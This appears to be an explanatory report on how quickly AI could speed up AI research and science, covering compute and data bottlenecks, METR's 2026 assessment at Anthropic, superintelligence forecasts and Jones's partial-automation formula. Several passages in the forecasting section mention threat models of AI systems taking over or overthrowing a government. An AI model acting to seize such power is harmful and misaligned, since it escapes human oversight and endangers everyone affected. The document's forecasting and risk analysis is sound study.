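They gathered figures on staff, wages, compute prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they analysed these in two ways.

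One analysis measures compute by its raw amount. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so compute and thinking look like good substitutes.

The other analysis counts how many experiments a company can run near the *frontier*, meaning at the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies did not seem to replace these experiments with more researchers, and the estimated elasticity is about −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two analyses disagree because frontier experiments became more expensive even though compute became cheaper.

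The data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this essentially assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so the low elasticity may partly reflect the assumption. The high estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated, and it fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when they used a different method.

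How much a compute shortage would slow automated research depends mostly on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Forethought argues that more efficient software reduces the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute.

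Both arguments have limits. More efficient software also lets companies train more powerful models, so experiments that have to grow with those models still need as large a share of the compute used in a full training run. Learning from experiments a thousandth of the size allows a thousand times as many, but that is a one-time gain. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to learn from ever smaller experiments or find methods that need few of them. Forethought thinks they might, because they could remove bugs in advance, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result is clear.

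Even if compute limits progress, the limit could be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then speed up software progress at most about thirtyfold, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about twelve days. If the elasticity were close to zero, there would be hardly any speed-up.

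### Learning when there is nobody to learn from

In a later article, Forethought considers how data might delay AI in three phases. In the first, companies keep scaling up their models until AI matches humans at AI research. A shortage of data could slow this phase, because AI has plenty of code to learn from but few records of how good researchers decide what to try. Companies might have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. This would postpone research automation, so the interval would start later but wouldn't necessarily be longer.

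In the second phase, the software explosion itself, Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to matter much, since better software can learn the same things from less data and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. It expects the lack of material about new ideas to be a bigger problem. Today's AI understands the transformer thanks to millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, so AI may understand its own inventions less well than it understands human ones. It could write its own training material, but that would take time and compute.

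Data quality is also a problem. Companies now improve their data by hiring experts. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly paid more than a hundred former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than any expert, it has to create harder problems and better solutions itself.

Forethought expects these problems to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose it would otherwise take four months to get from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step take 50 percent longer, the steps will take six months and six weeks, so the second will still be much faster than the first. The article says it would be surprising if data problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

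This argument works only if the problems are about equally bad at every step. They could get worse if each new method had less in common with anything humans had written about. One reader of the article raised the more basic objection that good research judgement in a changing field may require learning from very few examples, as people do. In that case, the explosion might not start until AI could learn as efficiently as humans.

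In the third phase, AI learns the many other jobs in the economy. During the explosion, companies would train AI mainly on AI research and related skills, such as mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so it could improve much faster at AI research than in distant fields. This lag is part of the expertise span. It could be close to zero for cyberattacks, because the training would already cover many of the skills needed, but longer for laboratory chemistry.

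Forethought thinks AI would close most of the gap quickly, because by then it would have found ways to learn from as little data as humans need, or less. Methods of learning tend to transfer well between fields, even though skills often don't. For example, the AlphaZero learning method mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. If a thousand people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, although companies might refuse to share their data.

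Recordings can't supply knowledge that nobody has yet. Chan and colleagues point out that in biology, the experiments needed to discover it can be slow and expensive.

### Why the loop can't become instant

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Even if automated researchers worked out what to change within minutes, they would have to wait that long for any improvement that required a new model.

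Forethought suggests several ways to reduce the delay caused by training new models. AI researchers could improve the tools around an existing model or give it a short period of extra training. They could also use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could cut a two-month run to a third of the time, about 20 days, and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. If companies kept using efficiency gains this way, training time might eventually approach zero.

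Growth can reach a vertical asymptote, meaning infinity by a fixed date, only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Toby Ord proves this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* by assuming that feedback takes time, whereas the equations behind *r* treat it as instant. If each trip round the feedback loop takes at least a week, at most 52 full trips fit into a year. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total is finite too.

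Reaching infinity would take infinitely many trips, so the generation time must also shrink quickly enough for all of them to fit into a finite time. If the trips take one month, half a month, a quarter of a month and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two months. If they take one month, half a month, a third of a month and so on, the total grows without limit, so the trips are never all finished. Even a small fixed improvement on each trip is enough to produce the asymptote if infinitely many trips fit into a finite time, but no rate of improvement per trip can produce it otherwise.

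Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might improve some of the tools around it in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes AI better. Improving pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. He finds it plausible that once the generation time stops falling, progress would continue at a steady exponential rate for a while and then level off.

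This result rules out infinite growth, but finite growth could still be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the generation time fell to a minimum of one month and each generation doubled the quality of the software. After a year at that pace, the software would be 4,096 times better. At the present rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, it would be only about six times better.

### What nobody has measured

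In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how close today's AI companies are to self-sustaining acceleration. They calculate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point rise on an index of general AI capability must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Based on reports from AI engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising.

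Better estimates would require data that only AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how quickly their software is becoming more efficient and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. They also want to know how companies divide their research budgets between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times as well.

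The rate of efficiency progress may be the most valuable of these figures to know. Published estimates differ by about a factor of ten, and Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Explosions occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

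Company records may not settle how much compute matters, because compute and research staff have grown together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The largest of these tests would need as much compute as training a leading model, so very few organisations could run them.

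## How much has AI sped up AI research so far, and what do forecasters expect?

In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders examine the kind of internal records that Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

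### What METR found at Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The published evidence is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

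When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with them less informative.

The estimate also depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and otherwise no change of pace. The scores of internal models rule out that reading, and the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but outsiders cannot test those models.

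Revenue offers a way to check for acceleration without relying on benchmarks, but it is easy to misread. Todd (2026) finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of revenue rose.

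Anthropic's estimates are close to METR's. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in a private version of the document was just below 2x, and that METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in it. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. The agreement between the two figures is some evidence that they are right, though both come from the same company's data.

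METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

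Readers can't verify much of this because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose when a conclusion depended on redacted material. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

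METR did not find that AI had automated AI research. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". At least at Anthropic, the period after research is automated had therefore not begun as of October 2026, and METR was measuring progress towards it.

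### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled a company's overall rate of progress, it must have made its researchers much more than twice as fast, because their work is only one of the inputs to progress. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

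Cotra measures capability by *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better methods. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so better methods must supply all of the extra progress. Suppose an index of capability used to rise by 10 points a year, with 5 points from compute and 5 from methods. For the index to rise by 20 points while compute still contributes 5, methods must contribute 15, three times as much as before. If methods had supplied two-thirds of the old progress, they would have to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

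Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better methods. If experiment compute stays on its old path, the pace of progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labour, so doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Anthropic's human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to supply the extra labour. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the speed-up would be about tenfold, but she stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

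Ten times the labour differs from ten times the staff, because people have to coordinate and a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Cotra illustrates ten times the labour by asking the reader to imagine that every researcher at Anthropic experiences ten days for each day that passes outside. She doubts that the company could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

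Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits her figure well. But people have been bad at judging how much AI helps them. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's randomised trial from early 2025, in which AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 percent slower, though the programmers believed they had been about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown no longer applies. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but could not get a reliable answer, partly because many programmers refused to work without AI.

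Staff estimates had already caused disagreement in the spring. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt took a reported fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI assistance if its technical employees could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. He thought it very unlikely that AI was already that useful.

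Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code makes them about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight).

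That result barely depends on whether extra code can substitute for other work. If it mostly can't, researchers would spend less of their time coding, so an eightfold rise in code would mean that AI had made coding at least 23 times faster. The time freed for other work would still raise their overall productivity about 2.75-fold. If code is instead a near-perfect substitute for other work, researchers would spend almost all day coding, and a fourfold increase in hourly output would be enough to explain the extra code. Their overall productivity would then rise about 3.1-fold.

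The quality of the extra code is a bigger problem. AI may use more lines to do the same job, speed up unimportant code the most, or lead researchers to write programs they hardly need. When Kwa assumes that AI's code is 1.83 times as wordy and that important code benefits less, the gain falls to about twofold. His central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5-fold.

METR has also tried a new kind of experiment that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was one task with a clear score, so it doesn't show how much AI helps people decide what to research. It does suggest that a newer model can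 make a large difference even to people who already have a good one.

Kwa's estimate of 2.5 covers only coding in the spring, while Cotra's estimate of ten covers everything that AI did for researchers by the autumn. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the speed-up in overall progress that she starts from. If overall progress has become 1.4 times as fast, as METR's estimate for all developers suggests, the first two steps of her calculation give a labour speed-up of only about three.

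### AI or more experiments?

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but a company can also put more chips into experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do so. If AI lets a researcher design and program ten experiments instead of one, most of the benefit is lost unless the company has enough chips to run them.

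Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × experiment compute<sup>0.45</sup>. If AI makes labour three times as productive and the company triples its experiment compute, software progress becomes three times as fast. Under this formula, labour accounts for 55 percent of the speedup and compute for 45 percent. Applying the same split to the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI reduces AI's share to 44 percent and assigns 36 percent to experiment compute. The other 20 percent still comes from METR's non-AI causes.

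The objection also undermines Cotra's second step, which assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before. If compute grew in proportion to AI's help, a two- to threefold speed-up in methods would take only two to three times the labour, rather than four to nine times. That range is much closer to Kwa's figure than to the twelvefold gain reported by staff.

But Tadepalli infers what Anthropic did from what it would have been sensible to do. Chips are expensive and in demand, and any used for experiments can't be used to serve customers or train the next model. If Anthropic increased its experiments by less than AI increased its researchers' output, AI explains more of the acceleration. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026,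 compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Steady fourfold annual growth would have contributed to progress before the acceleration as well as after it, so experiment compute can explain the acceleration only if it started growing faster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how companies allocate compute, which could help show whether it did.

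AI's help can grow with every new model, but experiment compute can grow only as fast as the company can buy chips or take them from other uses. If extra experiments caused much of the speedup in 2026, progress could stop accelerating once chips run short.

METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up is compatible with its judgement, reported by Bot Mutiny, that AI still needs human help to contribute much to the most important parts of model training. If a human researcher has the idea and AI writes the code, runs the experiments and fixes whatever breaks, the research will go much faster even if the AI would have got nowhere alone. Kwa reports that Anthropic described its own acceleration this way in April, as mainly in engineering and not in research judgement. A twofold speed-up therefore doesn't mean that research is nearly automated, because the remaining human work could be essential even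 if it takes few hours.

### Milestones on the way to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, divides the path to superintelligence into milestones in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The first is the *automated coder*, which can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. Next is the *superhuman AI researcher*, which can replace all the human researchers too, so it marks the start of the interval. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work. *Superintelligence* exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the typical professional.

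The model estimates when coding will be automated by extrapolating from METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the length of the programming tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. It then adjusts for changes in compute and staff and for AI's growing help with the research. After coding is automated, progress toward a superhuman researcher depends mostly on *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Better coding matters less and less because the project runs short of compute for its experiments.

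After that, AI in the model improves itself without humans. The fastest takeoffs usually happen when better taste alone is enough to make each doubling of capability quicker than the last. That depends on how fast taste improves compared with how fast good ideas become scarce, the same comparison that *r* describes. In some simulations, superintelligence arrives within months of the superhuman researcher, while in others the acceleration dies out and superintelligence doesn't arrive until there is more compute.

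Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used the model to estimate the time from an automated coder to superintelligence. The result was a 26 percent chance of less than a year and a 43 percent chance of less than three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In mid-2026 the project updated the model to include the time it takes to retrain an AI with new methods, which lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

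METR's assessment came next. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, moved its forecasts much earlier. All of its forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest estimate gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

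Other forecasts start from different events. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* cites estimates collected by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, as well as one from Forethought. The table lists these with Davidson's older figure and the latest views of the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano.

| Forecast | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Time from AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them | About 3 years |
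| METR and the Forecasting Research Institute | Chance that AI research is three times as fast by 2029 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
| Forethought | Chance that over 3 years of progress fit into less than 1 year once AI research is fully automated | About 60% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Time from an automated coder to superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65%, depending on the author |
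| Christiano, November 2026 | Chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | About 1 in 3 |

Only Forethought's estimate starts at the beginning of the interval. Lifland's starts earlier, so it includes the time needed to automate research taste. The two forecasts from November 2026 start from the present, so they cover both the remaining work of automation and what follows. Christiano's one-in-three scenario therefore leaves well under a year for the research span. Mowshowitz reports that he thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that he wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

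None of these estimates covers the execution span for a particular weapon. Even Christiano's estimate, which concerns the power to overthrow a government, is about the most capable system that might exist, not what a terrorist group could build with a weaker system.

### How the forecasts have fared

Most older forecasts of AI progress turned out too slow. The AI Futures Project notes that in 2020 Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050, and that Davidson's 2023 model predicted AGI in 2040 with his own settings. Compute and algorithms then both improved faster than he had assumed, and the same model with updated figures gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Other forecasts were too fast. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

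People close to the subject were still too cautious in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Superforecasters gave a threefold acceleration an 8 percent chance. Anthropic's estimated pace is still below threefold, and the figure for all developers is only 1.4, but 8 percent now looks low with at least two years left in the forecast period.

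The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its April 2025 model predicted superhuman coding in 2027 or 2028. The December version moved that to 2032, mostly because the forecasters had changed how they modelled automation, and less because of real-world events. Eleven months later they expected a more demanding milestone in 2027. In mid-2026 they judged that AI progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*, but after METR's assessment Mowshowitz thought it was several months ahead of the scenario. A forecast that can move by five years within a year is a poor basis for precise planning, even if its latest version is the best available.

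The recent agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines mainly because of the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz describes Christiano's new predictions as another response to that estimate. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, or if Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, both forecasts will share the error. Todd instead extrapolates from Anthropic's record of how much research Claude leads. He finds that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might have almost fully automated it by the end of that year.

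This history is all about when AI would reach some level of ability. Nobody can score forecasts of how fast AI will progress after AI research is automated, because that hasn't happened yet. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote in December 2025 that he did not trust the project's model very much on dates, and trusted it even less on takeoff speeds.

Most of the forecasts also treat AI research as a single activity. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* instead rates ten areas of it on how easily AI could speed them up, using factors such as clear feedback, the need for new insights and dependence on compute. Work on making models more capable averages 6.45 out of 10, and work on making them safe 5.21. Based on these ratings, which are rough judgements made after about a week's work, the paper predicts that most capabilities research will become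 ten times faster before safety research does. The main exception is the search for better pre-training algorithms, which scores only 5.37 because it needs so much compute. Areas that are harder to speed up could therefore hold back AI research as a whole.

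## How much faster does a field move when only part of its research is automated?

A company whose AI has taken over AI research can use that AI in other fields, such as chemistry and engineering. In many of them, AI will be able to read, calculate and plan before it can do the experiments. How much faster these fields then move depends on what the unautomated part consists of.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggested asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and on what timescale. He borrowed the idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots helps little once it runs out of planes. Similarly, the *marginal returns to intelligence* are the extra progress that comes from adding intelligence while everything else stays the same, and they shrink when something else is scarce. For example, biologists have to wait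 for cells and animals to grow, and particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them.

Amodei still expects high returns in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half the field's progress. He thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, and many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. These examples suggest insight was scarce, but they are all successes chosen in hindsight.

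### Three quantities

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns Amodei's question into a formula. He imagines a laboratory that spends a fixed budget on many tasks to make the fastest possible progress towards one outcome, such as a cancer drug or better software. Three quantities determine how much AI helps:

- γ (gamma) is the share of the tasks that AI does.
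- *C* is AI's cost advantage at those tasks. If *C* is 100, a dollar spent on AI gets a hundred times as much done as a dollar spent on people.
- θ (theta) describes how strongly the tasks depend on one another. The lower it is, the more the worst-performed tasks hold back the rest.

Jones explains θ through different kinds of average. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each performed at level 1, and one of them becomes a billion times better. The ordinary average rises to about 500 million. The harmonic average, which corresponds to a θ of −1, stays below 2 however much that task improves, because the other task is still at level 1.

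In Jones's growth equation, the progress that a given budget buys is proportional to

[γ(μ/*M*)<sup>*b*</sup> + (1 − γ)(*w*/*H*)<sup>*b*</sup>]<sup>−1/*b*</sup>, where *b* = θ/(θ − 1).

Here μ/*M* is the cost of a unit of work done by AI, and *w*/*H* is the cost of the same work done by a person, so *C* is the second divided by the first. If people did everything, γ would be 0 and the expression would shrink to *H*/*w*. Dividing by that gives the speed-up over a laboratory without AI:

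speed-up = [(1 − γ) + γ*C*<sup>−*b*</sup>]<sup>−1/*b*</sup>

As AI gets better and cheaper without limit, the term containing *C* approaches zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of (1 − γ)<sup>−1/*b*</sup>. When θ is −1, *b* is one half, so the ceiling is 1/(1 − γ)<sup>2</sup>.

| Share of tasks automated | θ = −1, AI 100 times as cost-effective | θ = −1, ceiling | Perfect dependence, AI 100 times as cost-effective | Perfect dependence, ceiling |
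|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 4 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 28 | 100 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 84 | 10,000 | 50 | 100 |

The fourfold ceiling at 50 percent automation comes from two doublings. When AI does its half of the tasks almost perfectly and at almost no cost, the harmonic average doubles. The laboratory can then move the money it used to spend on that half to the tasks people still do, which doubles the work done on them and doubles progress again.

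Tasks depend on one another perfectly when progress requires all of them in fixed proportions, so extra work on one is useless without extra work on the others. In the formula, θ then falls towards minus infinity, *b* becomes 1 and the speed-up is 1/[(1 − γ) + γ/*C*]. This is *Amdahl's law*, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a system runs when only part of it improves. For example, a program that spends half its time on a step nobody can speed up will never run more than twice as fast.

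Jones links Amdahl's law to a θ of −1 instead of perfect dependence. Both links are correct, depending on whether the laboratory can move spending between tasks. If it can't, a θ of −1 produces Amdahl's law exactly. In his growth equation it can, so a θ of −1 allows larger gains and Amdahl's law appears only when dependence is perfect.

At 50 percent automation, an AI that is a hundred times as cost-effective as people would speed up the field 3.3-fold, and an infinitely capable AI would speed it up only fourfold. Giving the weaker AI more tasks would help far more than improving it. The AI's quality matters much more once it does nearly all the tasks, because few human tasks are left to slow the research.

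Jones's own examples give higher ceilings because he starts from today's laboratories, where he assumes machines already do half of the tasks and account for a third of the spending. If machines became infinitely good at those tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If they also took over 90 percent of the tasks people now do, it could be up to 225 times as fast, or 2.25 times the hundredfold ceiling in the table. But much of the machines' share of spending goes on telescopes, buildings and materials, which better AI doesn't directly improve. If AI can improve only half of the machine tasks, the factor of 2.25 falls to 1.44.

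### How much do research tasks depend on one another?

The ceilings depend heavily on θ. At 90 percent automation, the ceiling is about 32-fold if θ is −2, 100-fold if it is −1, and 1,000-fold if it is −½.

The best direct evidence Jones cites is his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They analysed hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a negative θ in every one, with a median of about −1. But they estimated θ from differences between teammates, and nobody knows whether a brilliant AI working with slow humans would follow the same pattern as a brilliant scientist working with weaker colleagues.

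History also suggests that research tasks depend on one another. Jones's computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold radically improved one part of drug design without greatly speeding up the rest. Another economist, Charles Jones, observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but has not made us 100 million times as productive.

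These examples rule out the possibility that vastly improving one task is enough to vastly speed up a whole field, but they don't show how strongly progress depends on the other tasks. If the calculation was 5 percent of an economist's work, making it infinitely fast would speed up economics by 17 percent with a θ of −½ and by 8 percent with a θ of −2. That difference would be very hard to detect in the history of a discipline.

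### From mathematics to chemistry

Jones expects superintelligence to greatly speed up progress in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. He thinks progress in drug development and particle physics might accelerate only modestly. In his model, with a θ of −1, progress can't become ten times faster until AI takes over about half of the tasks that people now do. Even millions of cheap AI geniuses in a data centre couldn't produce that speedup if more than half of the work had to happen outside it.

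Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude and included scenarios for how much AI could raise output in different fields. The figures here come from a Chinese press report on the study, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). If every scientist used today's AI wherever it can help, output would roughly double in statistics and computer science but rise only 1.4-fold in chemistry. If AI did all the work that requires no physical presence, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as statistics, economics and mathematics, and three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science. Laboratory scientists spend about 40 percent of their working hours on tasks that have to be done by hand.

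The study assumes that $6 of AI can replace an hour of a researcher's time that costs $95, which makes AI about 16 times as cost-effective. With that advantage, 60 percent automation and a θ of −1, Jones's formula gives a 3.3-fold speed-up, within the study's range for laboratory sciences. Halving the price of AI would double the speed-up in a fully automated field, but would raise this one only to about 3.9-fold. Even if AI were free, this field's speed-up would be 6.25-fold. These figures are scenarios that assume scientists everywhere adopt the tools.

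That ceiling is below the tenfold increase in major discoveries that Amodei thinks possible in biology, mainly because his "virtual biologist" also invents new methods and runs experiments, either through laboratory robots or by directing human staff. If robots took over half of the manual work, 80 percent of the tasks would be automated and the ceiling would rise to 25. The two views therefore differ much more over how much manual work AI can take over than over how clever it will be.

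### Time that money can't buy

Many steps in research take a fixed amount of time, however much money is spent on them. A bacterial culture takes days to grow, and a study of a drug's effects after a year takes at least a year. Jones's equation leaves out such steps. It makes progress proportional to the budget, so in the model a laboratory with twice as much money moves twice as fast.

Suppose a project would take human researchers ten years, including two spent waiting for results they need before they can continue. AI can speed up the other eight years but not the waiting.

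| Speed-up of the work | Time spent working | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 10 years | 1 |
| 4-fold | 2 years | 4 years | 2.5 |
| 28-fold | 3.4 months | 2.3 years | 4.4 |
| 100-fold | 1 month | 2.1 years | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | None | 2 years | 5 |

This is Amdahl's law again, applied to calendar time. In Jones's model, AI that speeds up the work a hundredfold looks 25 times as useful as AI that speeds it up fourfold. But here the project takes four years with the fourfold speedup and still takes just over two with the hundredfold speedup. Once the work goes 28 times as fast, doubling its speed would save less than two months, while halving the waiting would save a year.

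A project takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, unless AI finds a way to avoid some of them. Eight three-month experiments take two years if each depends on the result of the last, but only three months if they are independent and the laboratory is equipped to run them all at once.

Amodei acknowledges that such chains may put a lower limit on how long a major project takes. He also argues that many, perhaps most, of biology's important discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue hundreds at once. This would speed up the field much more than it would speed up any single project. If AI started a hundred projects like the one above on the same day, none would produce finished results for two years, and then many would at once. Over a decade, the field would have moved far faster, but a group that needed one particular result would still have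 waited two years for it. That wait matters for forecasts of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker may need only one result.

A survey described in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) asked scientists about a similar case. The 250 respondents imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and nearly all expected AI to bring it sooner. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report in *Science at the Frontier* that respondents most often gave faster completion of research tasks as the reason. Completing tasks faster would shorten the eight years of work but not the two years of waiting.

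### More ideas than anyone can test

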